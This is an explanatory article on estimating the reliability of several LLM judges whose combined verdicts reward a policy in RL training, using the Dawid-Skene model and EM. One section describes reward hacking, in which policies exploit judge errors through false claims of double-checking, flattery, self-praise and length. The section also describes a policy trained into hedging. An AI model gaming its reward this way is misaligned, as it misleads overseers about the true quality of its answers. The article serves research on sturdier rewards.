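# Estimating the reliability of several LLM judges whose combined verdict is a training reward

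## Why use several LLM judges as a reward, and why ask how reliable each is?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's response. Researchers first used judges in evaluations, as a cheap substitute for human raters. Many now also use them in training, where a judge grades a model's answer to a prompt and the grade serves as the reward, the number that training tries to increase. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. Every judge makes mistakes, so developers often use several and combine their verdicts. The best way to combine them depends on how often each judge errs and in which direction, but the tasks that call for judges are the ones where nobody has the correct answers needed to measure those errors.

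Training needs no judge when a program can check the response, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one or by running code against its tests. No such program exists for a question about a drug interaction. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions of this kind. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for a good response, and GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's responses against it. Human experts could in principle do the grading, but the medical set holds about 20,000 prompts and the policy wrote 16 responses to each, so a single pass through the set produces about 320,000 responses. They can't be graded in advance because the policy writes them during training.

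### One training step

Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common choice in work on judge rewards, which compares responses to the same prompt with each other. In an invented example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The policy writes six responses, and three judges each pass or fail every response. A response earns a reward of 1 if at least two judges pass it and 0 otherwise.

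| Response | Truth (unknown in training) | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | pass | pass | pass | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | correct | pass | pass | fail | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | correct | pass | fail | fail | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | fail | pass | pass | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | wrong | fail | fail | fail | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | wrong | fail | fail | fail | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the group-relative advantage. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ it is

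$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is +1 or −1. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the policy may move at once. Judge A was right all six times, but judges B and C outvoted it twice, so the update reinforces response 4, which is wrong, as strongly as it reinforces response 1.

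The formula affects how much a judge error matters. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If the judges pass eight of 16 responses, each passed response has an advantage of 1. If they pass only one, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, the largest possible in a group of 16. So when all 16 responses to a hard prompt are wrong and the judges pass one by mistake, the policy is trained toward that wrong response with the largest possible advantage.

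Combining verdicts is partly a way to reduce noise, since a judge that samples its output can grade the same response differently on different calls. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), judge models scored four candidate answers for each of 1,753 test items, and an item counted as right only when the correct answer scored strictly highest. The full-size model's accuracy rose from 71.7% with one call per answer to 81.5% with the mean of eight calls. Some of that gain may come from a drop in ties, from 20.4% of items to 4.5%, but averaging does reduce the random part of a judge's error. It doesn't correct errors the judge makes every time. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) lists the familiar ones: a preference for long answers, for answers in a certain position, or for the judge's own writing. Panels therefore combine different models, in the hope that their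 consistent errors differ.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

A judge that grades pass or fail can err in two ways, and each needs its own number. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge passes a response that is correct. Specificity is the probability that it fails a response that is wrong, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Suppose that two judges grade the same 100 responses, of which 40 are correct and 60 wrong:

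| | Correct, passed | Correct, failed | Wrong, passed | Wrong, failed | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 38 | 2 | 18 | 42 | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Strict judge | 22 | 18 | 2 | 58 | 80% | 55% | 97% |

Both judges are right on 80 of 100 responses, but they would make very different rewards. The lenient judge passes 56 responses, 18 of them wrong, so nearly a third of the responses it rewards are wrong. The strict judge passes 24, of which only 2 are wrong, but it withholds the reward from almost half of the correct responses. A pass from the strict judge means that the response is very probably correct, while a fail is weaker evidence, since 18 of the 76 responses it fails are correct. The lenient judge's fails are more reliable than its passes.

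Another problem with accuracy is that it shifts as the proportion of correct responses changes during training. If the policy improves until 80 of 100 responses are correct, the lenient judge's accuracy rises to 90% and the strict judge's drops to about 63%, even though neither judge's sensitivity or specificity has changed.

Real judges differ in just this way. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had eight judges decide whether a cited source supports a claim, for 624 citations in a report that they had deliberately seeded with errors, and compared the verdicts with human-reviewed labels. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B came out close together on F1, a one-number summary that combines both kinds of error: 0.671 and 0.649. Yet GPT-5.4-mini wrongly failed 18% of the supported citations and GPT-OSS-120B 47%. Since 18.4% of the citations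 were truly supported, these figures also imply that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly passed about 14% of the unsupported ones and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. As a reward, the first would spend some four in ten of its passes on bad citations and the second about one in six. (Leung and colleagues trained no policy, so this is what the verdicts would pay for, on that one report.)

A judge's errors can also be almost all of one kind. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 200 sampled answers to short factual questions, none of the judges tested accepted an answer that human annotators had rejected, so every error was a rejection of a correct answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked candidate judges on medical rubrics against a panel of three stronger models and found the reverse. Of all the verdicts by Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the judges,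 37.1% credited a criterion that the panel rejected and only 1.0% rejected one that the panel accepted.

### Equal votes, hand-set weights and estimated reliability

The reward in the warfarin example came from a majority vote, which counts every judge equally and passes a response when more than half of them do. Averaging also weights judges equally, but combines scores instead of votes. Neither method requires any knowledge of the judges, and most ensembles use one of the two, as Ahn notes. A majority vote works well when the judges are equally reliable. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if one judge is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 81.6% of the time, and the developer would have done far better to use the best judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*,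 Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in training, where a policy rewarded with the plain mean of two judges scored between the policies trained on each judge separately.

A developer who suspects that Judge A is the best of the three can set weights by hand, say three votes for A and one each for B and C. This corrects both mistakes in the example, since response 3 now passes with three votes of five and response 4 fails with two. But the developer has little basis for choosing a weight of three. Gunjal and colleagues set weights by hand for the criteria in their rubrics, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, and they describe such fixed sums as sometimes brittle and hard to tune. A medical expert can say which criteria matter most, but how often a given model will pass a wrong answer about warfarin is an empirical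 question, and medical expertise gives little guidance on it. A single weight per judge also cannot capture the difference between the lenient and the strict judge above, because it counts a judge's pass and its fail equally.

The alternative is to estimate each judge's reliability and use the estimates to set the weights. With human labels, this is ordinary supervised learning. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a separate classifier for every judge, task and metric, trained on human expert scores to predict whether that judge will be reliable on a given item. Each new task then needs new expert scores, but LLM judges are used because those scores are scarce. The Dawid-Skene model (1979) doesn't need expert scores because it estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges.

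On fixed sets of responses, weights learned this way do modestly better than equal weights. Ahn compared combined scores with human ratings of 360 dialogue responses. The rank correlation was 0.672 for the plain mean of five judges, 0.695 for Dawid-Skene and 0.705 for AGORA, a different model that also learns its weights without human labels. On 19,725 translated segments, the three correlations were 0.416, 0.423 and 0.426. These comparisons tested evaluation only and did not train a policy.

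A judge's confidence is different from its reliability. Liu and colleagues also tried a reward that gives a judge more weight on a response when its probabilities concentrate on one rating. That weight comes from the judge's output on that response, not from an estimate of how often the judge is right. If a judge is confident but wrong about a whole class of responses, weighting by confidence makes its mistakes count for more.

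### Why an error costs more in a reward than in an evaluation

In an evaluation, a judge's mistakes distort the model's score but don't change its responses. Suppose 5% of a model's responses open by claiming to have double-checked the answer, and the judges pass all of these whether or not the answer is right. The measured pass rate is then at most five points too high.

When the same judges supply the training reward, the responses change. Those that open with the double-checking claim get higher rewards than others in their group, so their advantage is positive on average and the next batch contains more of them. If each update raised the odds of such an opening by a tenth (an invented but not extreme rate), fifty updates would take it from 5% of responses to 86%. The judges would then be wrong far more often than at the start, even though they hadn't changed, because the policy would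 be producing more of the responses they misjudge. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the updates favour whatever gets too high a reward.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits the judges' errors, so the reward rises without a matching improvement in the responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it as a policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences, and measures it by how far that judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge from another model family on unfamiliar test prompts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery of the user, self-praise and sheer length among its common forms. Reward hacking can occur without any sign in the training reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak judge, that judge's reward kept rising while the reward from their stronger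 panel levelled off.

A policy can exploit false passes in this way, so low specificity is the more obvious danger. Low sensitivity is also harmful, and Leung and colleagues expect a judge that fails many good responses to leave the policy with little signal and perhaps to teach it to hedge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that a strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy then said "I don't know" for 98% of such capitals that it had known. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges shared the same doubt about those answers.

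Any scheme that weights judges by their reliability therefore raises two questions. The first is whether each judge's sensitivity and specificity can be estimated from the verdicts alone, without correct answers. The second is whether that estimate still holds after hundreds of updates have pushed the policy towards responses that the weighted verdict scores too highly. Even a good early estimate may not hold later, because it describes how the judges behave on the policy's early responses, and training keeps replacing those responses.

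## How does the Dawid-Skene model estimate reliability without correct answers?

Clinicians make mistakes when they compile patient records, and often nobody can establish afterwards what the right entry would have been. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) presented a model that estimates each clinician's error rates even when the patient's "true" response is unavailable.

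Their data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once. The copy of the data in CRAN's *Package {rater}*, an add-on for the statistics language R, contains 315 ratings. All seven ratings agree for only 16 patients, and the first anaesthetist's own three ratings were not all the same for 13. The data list the patient, the anaesthetist and the rating, but not the correct rating. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate both the patients' true categories and the anaesthetists' error rates from these data.

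The mathematics does not require human raters. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) applied the same method to models that detect seizures in newborns, estimating a sensitivity and a specificity for each model. For LLM judges, a response replaces the patient and a pass or fail replaces the four-point rating.

### The model

The model describes how a table of verdicts could have come about. Each response has a hidden label, correct or wrong, and the probability that it is correct is the prior, $\pi$. Each judge then passes or fails the response with probabilities that depend only on the hidden label. Judge $j$ passes a correct response with probability $s_j$, its sensitivity, and fails a wrong one with probability $c_j$, its specificity. These probabilities form the judge's confusion matrix. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity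 of 0.8 it looks like this:

| True label | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row of the 2 × 2 matrix sums to one, so two numbers describe the whole matrix. The anaesthetists used a four-point scale, so each of them has a 4 × 4 matrix with 12 free numbers. The model has to estimate 60 error rates for the five anaesthetists from 315 ratings.

The Dawid-Skene model relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is constant behaviour. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states it, an annotator's answer depends on an item only through the item's true label. The model therefore assumes that a judge is as likely to pass a subtly wrong answer as an absurd one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling data with several language models, describes an extension called GLAD that drops this assumption.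 In GLAD, annotator $m$ labels item $i$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i})$, where $\alpha_m$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ measures how easy the item is.

The second assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. If Judge A passes 20% of wrong responses and Judge B passes 30%, then under conditional independence 6% of wrong responses pass both judges, because A's chance of passing a wrong response is 20% whether or not B passes it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that LLM judges often violate this assumption because they share training data, architectures and prompts.

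With both assumptions in place, the probability of any row of verdicts is a matter of multiplication. Take three judges with these rates, and let half of all responses be correct:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The probability that A passes a response, B fails it and C passes it is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108 if the response is correct and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056 if it is wrong. Weighting each case by 0.5 and adding gives 0.054 + 0.028 = 0.082, so the model predicts this pattern for 82 of every 1,000 responses.

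The likelihood extends the calculation to the whole table. Write $v_{ij} = 1$ if judge $j$ passes response $i$ and $v_{ij} = 0$ if it fails it. For $N$ responses and $J$ judges,

$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left[\pi\prod_{j=1}^{J}s_j^{v_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-v_{ij}} + (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)^{v_{ij}}c_j^{1-v_{ij}}\right]$$

The exponents select $s_j$ for a pass and $1-s_j$ for a fail. The true labels don't appear in the formula because the sum inside the brackets covers both possible values. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the prior, sensitivities and specificities that make the observed verdicts most probable.

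### Why agreement reveals accuracy

A simplified form of the Dawid-Skene model makes it easier to see how verdicts alone can show which judge is accurate. Gao and Zhou (2013) describe this form, which uses a single number for each worker. Here the workers are the judges, and the number is a judge's accuracy, which the model assumes is the same for correct and wrong responses.

Suppose half of the responses are correct and three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first and second agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of responses, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. A developer can measure these three rates without knowing any correct answers. The rates already give some indication of the ranking, because the most accurate judge agrees with each of the others more often than those two agree with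 each other.

A change of scale turns the hint into exact values. Let $a_j = 2 \times \text{accuracy}_j - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Let $m_{jk} = 2 \times \text{agreement}_{jk} - 1$. Then the agreement between two judges is simply the product of their accuracies on the new scale:

$$m_{jk} = a_j a_k$$

The three observed values are $m_{12} = 0.48$, $m_{13} = 0.32$ and $m_{23} = 0.24$. Multiplying the first two gives $a_1^2 a_2 a_3$, and dividing by the third removes $a_2 a_3$, so

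$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

An $a_1$ of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. Swapping the judges in the same formula gives $a_2 = 0.6$ and $a_3 = 0.4$, which correspond to accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

The square root also has a negative solution, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Judges with these accuracies would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases. The developer has to assume that the judges mostly do better than chance. The formula also depends on conditional independence. If two judges share errors, they agree more often than independent judges of the same accuracy would, and the formula overestimates their accuracy.

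When each judge has both a sensitivity and a specificity, covariance replaces agreement. The covariance of two judges' verdicts measures how much more often both pass the same response than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. Under the model it equals

$$\mathrm{cov}(v_j, v_k) = \pi(1-\pi)(s_j + c_j - 1)(s_k + c_k - 1)$$

The term $s_j + c_j - 1$ is the difference between judge $j$'s pass rates on correct and on wrong responses. It takes the place of $a_j$ above, and three covariances again determine the three terms, up to a common factor that depends on the prior. That factor can be determined from how often each pattern of verdicts occurs across three judges, but not from pairs of judges alone. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reviews work that used such three-way statistics to prove that the model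 can be identified from the verdicts.

### Why each judge needs two rates

LLM judges can err far more in one direction than in the other, which a single accuracy per judge would not show, though it would be simpler to estimate. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Consensus*, using feedback for programming students. They had 14 language models each write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs from 69 school assignments. All 14 models then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models, so Jain and colleagues could calculate how often each judge erred in each direction.

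Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5-Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, missing most of it had little effect on overall accuracy. A judge that passes 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that passed everything.

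The worst single judge misjudged one model's share of valid feedback by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges cut the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 once Jain and colleagues had repaired most of the missing verdicts. But the vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because an item fails only if about half of the judges reject it, and most of them rarely reject anything. A rule that rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid caught 30.9% of invalid items and still passed 95.5% of valid ones, though Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

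Jain and colleagues also fitted a regression that estimates the fraction $g$ of each writing model's feedback that is valid. It also estimates two rates for each judge, the fraction $s$ of valid feedback it passes and the fraction $c$ of invalid feedback it rejects. The judge should then pass a fraction $g s + (1-g)(1-c)$ of a model's feedback. With human labels for five of the writing models, the largest error in the estimate of $g$ was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. The regression assumes that a judge's rates don't vary much with the model that wrote the feedback, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Dawid-Skene makes the same kind of assumption when it gives a judge one fixed confusion matrix.

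This is only one task, and judges are not always too lenient. In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B was far too strict. A developer therefore can't assume leniency and correct for it, but has to estimate the direction and size of each judge's bias.

### The posterior is a weighted vote

If the rates were known, Bayes' rule would turn a row of verdicts into a posterior, the probability that the response is correct. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the response is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. The prior odds are $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Each pass from judge $j$ multiplies the odds by $s_j/(1-c_j)$, the rate at which the judge passes correct responses divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Each fail multiplies the odds by $(1-s_j)/c_j$.

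| Judge | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.9 / 0.8) | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| B (0.8 / 0.7) | 2.67 | 0.286 |
| C (0.6 / 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.667 |

With a prior of 0.5, the odds start at 1. If A and C pass a response and B fails it, the odds become 4.5 × 0.286 × 1.5 = 1.93, a posterior of 0.66. If A fails a second response and B and C pass it, the odds become 0.125 × 2.67 × 1.5 = 0.5, a posterior of 0.33. A majority vote would pass both responses, but the second has a posterior below 0.5 because A's fail is stronger evidence than the two passes together.

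Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the posterior becomes a weighted vote:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{j\,\text{passes}}\log\frac{s_j}{1-c_j} + \sum_{j\,\text{fails}}\log\frac{1-s_j}{c_j}$$

A pass from A adds 1.50 to the total and a fail subtracts 2.08. B's verdicts add 0.98 or subtract 1.25, and C's add or subtract 0.41. Balasubramanian and colleagues write the same sum as a constant plus one weight per judge. The weight is the difference between what the judge's pass and fail contribute, which is 3.58 for A, 2.23 for B and 0.81 for C. They note that under conditional independence, no other way of combining the verdicts makes fewer errors if the weights are right.

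Weighting a judge's passes and fails separately distinguishes the lenient and strict judges in the previous section, which were both right on 80 of 100 responses. A pass from the strict judge multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 16.5, while its fail is weaker evidence and multiplies them by 0.47. A pass from the lenient judge multiplies the odds by 3.2, but its fail multiplies them by 0.07, which is strong evidence that the response is wrong. A judge that passes 70% of correct responses and 70% of wrong ones has a weight of zero. If a judge passes wrong responses more often than correct ones, its weight is negative and its pass counts against the response.

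The formula also explains why a veto suited the judges that Jain and colleagues tested. At a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, a pass multiplies the odds that an item is valid by only 1.28, while a fail multiplies them by 0.16. If 14 independent judges had exactly these rates and 92.5% of items were valid, eleven passes and three fails would lower an item's posterior probability of being valid to 0.43, so three fails would be enough to reject it. That is close to the threshold of four that worked best in practice, although real judges do not err independently.

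The prior matters most when the verdicts conflict. If only A passes a response, the verdicts multiply the prior odds by 4.5 × 0.286 × 0.667 = 0.86. The posterior is then 0.46 with a prior of 0.5, and 0.56 with a prior of 0.6. A response can therefore move from rejected to accepted, with no change in its own verdicts, because the other responses in the set have improved.

### Estimating the rates with EM

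The formula above gives the labels from the rates, but in practice nobody knows the rates. If the labels were known, the rates could be estimated by counting, a case that Dawid and Skene also treated. When both are unknown, expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the rates from the labels and the labels from the rates.

The E-step (for expectation) takes the current rates and computes the posterior $q_i$ for every response:

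$$q_i = \frac{\pi\prod_j s_j^{v_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-v_{ij}}}{\pi\prod_j s_j^{v_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-v_{ij}} + (1-\pi)\prod_j (1-c_j)^{v_{ij}}c_j^{1-v_{ij}}}$$

The M-step (for maximisation) takes these posteriors and recalculates the prior and the rates:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i \qquad s_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i v_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i} \qquad c_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)(1-v_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}$$

These are ordinary proportions, except that a response with a posterior of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct response and 0.3 of a wrong one. With more than two categories, the steps have the same form, but each response has one posterior per category and each judge has a full confusion matrix.

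The invented table shows one round of EM on 1,000 responses. The counts are exactly those the model predicts for judges A, B and C when half the responses are correct. EM starts with only the counts. For comparison, the last column gives the posterior that the true rates would produce.

| A | B | C | Responses | Majority vote | Posterior after first E-step | Posterior with true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
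| pass | pass | pass | 228 | correct | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| pass | pass | fail | 162 | correct | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| pass | fail | pass | 82 | correct | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| fail | pass | pass | 72 | correct | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| pass | fail | fail | 78 | wrong | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| fail | pass | fail | 88 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| fail | fail | pass | 118 | wrong | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| fail | fail | fail | 172 | wrong | 0.01 | 0.02 |

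The usual first guess is the majority vote, which labels 544 responses correct and 456 wrong. Comparing each judge's votes with these provisional labels gives the first estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. Judge A passed 472 of the 544 responses labelled correct, so its sensitivity starts at 0.87. It failed 378 of the 456 labelled wrong, so its specificity starts at 0.83. The corresponding estimates are 0.85 and 0.81 for B, and 0.70 and 0.74 for C. C's estimates are much higher than its true rates, which are both 0.6, because its own vote helped form the majority it is compared with.

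The E-step then updates the probability that each response is correct. For the 72 responses that A failed and B and C passed, the prior odds are 544/456 = 1.19. With the unrounded rates, A's fail multiplies these odds by 0.160, B's pass by 4.40 and C's pass by 2.71. The resulting odds are 2.27, which gives each of these responses a posterior probability of 0.69 of being correct. The majority vote had treated them as certainly correct.

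The M-step then recounts with the new posteriors. They add up to 544.2 correct responses, of which C passed 347.1, so C's estimated sensitivity falls to 347.1/544.2 = 0.64. The other estimates change in the same way:

| | From the majority vote | After one round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sensitivity / specificity | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| B: sensitivity / specificity | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
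| C: sensitivity / specificity | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Share of correct responses | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

One round moves B and C towards their true values. A's sensitivity first moves away from its true value, and later rounds bring it back. No round can lower the likelihood. The true values reproduce all eight counts exactly, so no other values can make this table more probable. Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure", and it is slow here. For the 72 disputed responses, the first three E-steps give posteriors of 0.69, 0.61 and 0.58, while the true rates give 0.33. A developer who stopped after three rounds would still pass these responses, which the fully fitted model rejects.

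A real sample of 1,000 responses would not match the predicted counts exactly, so the best-fitting values would differ somewhat from the true ones.

### Where EM starts and where it can get stuck

EM increases the likelihood from its starting point until no small change to the parameters improves it, but a better solution may exist elsewhere. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) attributes this to the likelihood not being convex, which makes the quality of EM's solution hard to characterise in general. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes that in 1979 nobody had worked out when the algorithm converges or when the verdicts determine the parameters.

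The worst wrong solution swaps the labels "correct" and "wrong". In the example, this gives A a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.1. These values and the matching ones for B and C predict the same eight counts as the true rates, so the likelihood can't distinguish between them. If EM ended there, responses that all three judges pass would get a 0.05 posterior probability of being correct. Starting from the majority vote normally prevents this, because that starting point assumes most judges are right more often than not.

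EM also fails if it begins by giving every response a posterior of 0.5. In the example, A passes 55% of all responses, so the M-step estimates that it passes 55% of the correct ones and 55% of the wrong ones. Under these estimates, A's verdict carries no information about whether a response is correct, and the same is true of B and C. The next E-step therefore returns 0.5 for every response, and EM never moves from its starting point. The starting guess has to favour some responses over others for EM to learn anything about the judges.

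EM can start from the majority vote, but that starting point is only as good as the majority. If several weak judges outvote one strong judge on many responses, EM starts by underestimating the strong judge's reliability and may settle on a solution that rates the weak judges as reliable. One precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Chen, Zhou, Jordan and a co-author proposed a two-stage algorithm because the likelihood is non-convex, which makes it hard to justify the standard estimator's performance in theory.

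With only two judges, every disagreement is a tie, so a majority vote can't settle it. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used Dawid-Skene to combine two language models' labels for about 35,000 code comments. The researchers had first coded 500 comments by hand to guide the models' labelling. A developer who has hand labels like these can also use them as EM's starting guess.

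Even from a good starting point, EM can produce rates that are too extreme. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reports that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and that examples appear in the original 1979 paper. An estimate of 0 can distort the result because the E-step multiplies the rates together. If a judge's estimated specificity is 1, its false positive rate is 0, so a single pass from that judge sets the posterior probability of a correct answer to 1, whatever the other judges decided.

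In the anaesthetists' data, for example, one patient was rated 3 five times and 4 twice, yet EM puts the patient in category 4 when it starts from the share of ratings in each category. The fitted model has only five patients in category 3, and neither of the two anaesthetists who chose 4 gave that rating to any of them. Their estimated probability of rating a category 3 patient as 4 is therefore zero, so the model gives category 3 zero probability for this patient despite the five ratings of 3. Category 4 may be right, but five patients are weak evidence that the two anaesthetists never make this error.

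Pullin and colleagues avoid such estimates with a Bayesian version of the model, which adds a mild prior belief about each judge. By default, this has roughly the effect of adding eight imaginary verdicts for each true label, 60% of them right. If a judge has failed all six of the responses known to be wrong, a plain count gives a specificity of 1. Adding the imaginary verdicts lowers the estimate to (6 + 4.8)/(6 + 8) = 0.77, so one mistaken pass can no longer override the rest of the panel. If the judge had correctly failed 600 out of 600, the estimate would be 0.995, because the prior belief matters little once there is enough evidence. When the true labels are hidden, this arithmetic is only approximate because the model is also uncertain about which responses were wrong.

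## How many judges and verdicts do the estimates need?

The EM example above used 1,000 responses whose pattern counts matched the model's predictions exactly. Counts from real verdicts don't match so well. If the panel has too few judges, several different sets of error rates predict the same verdicts, and collecting more responses can't show which set is right. A large enough panel removes this ambiguity in principle, but with few responses, chance variation in the counts can still make the estimates inaccurate.

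### Counting unknowns

The Dawid-Skene model for $J$ pass/fail judges has $2J+1$ unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge, and the share of correct responses. The data are the frequencies of the $2^J$ possible verdict patterns. These frequencies sum to one, so only $2^J-1$ are free.

| Judges | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

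Two judges are too few. Suppose both pass 39% of responses, both fail 29%, and each passes 16% that the other fails. All three explanations below predict exactly those frequencies:

| Explanation | Share correct | Judge A: sensitivity / specificity | Judge B: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 50% | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| B is better | 50% | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
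| A is perfect | 55% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.64 |

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) attributes to the statistician Joseph Kruskal the general result that a two-way table has no unique decomposition into two or more hidden classes. His uniqueness theorem requires at least three observed variables.

Three judges supply exactly as many frequencies as there are unknowns, which leaves nothing over to test the assumptions with. Suppose that half of the responses are correct, that Judge A is right 80% of the time, and that B and C are each right 70% of the time. B and C share some mistakes, so they agree on 74% of responses instead of the 58% that conditional independence predicts. The agreement formula then puts A's accuracy at 67% and that of B and C at 85%. The best judge comes out worst, and if the errors fall equally on correct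 and wrong responses, these false rates reproduce the frequencies of all eight patterns. A developer would see a perfect fit. (Some tables do give a warning, for example when two pairs of judges agree more than half the time and the third pair less, which no set of valid accuracies can produce here.)

A fourth judge makes a test possible. On the scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agreement $m_{jk}$ of two independent judges is the product of their accuracies, so

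$$m_{AB}\,m_{CD} = m_{AC}\,m_{BD} = m_{AD}\,m_{BC}$$

If Judge D is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the others, the first two products are 0.038 and the third is 0.115. The mismatch points to either B and C or A and D, but doesn't show which pair.

The count also assumes that every judge carries some information. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) shows that at least three judges must do better or worse than guessing. Adding ten judges that guess to a panel of two useful ones therefore doesn't help to estimate reliability.

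### The mirror solution

Adding judges doesn't remove the swapped solution from the previous section, in which each sensitivity $s_j$ becomes $1-c_j$, each specificity $c_j$ becomes $1-s_j$ and the prior $\pi$ becomes $1-\pi$. To rule it out, the developer still has to assume that the judges mostly beat chance.

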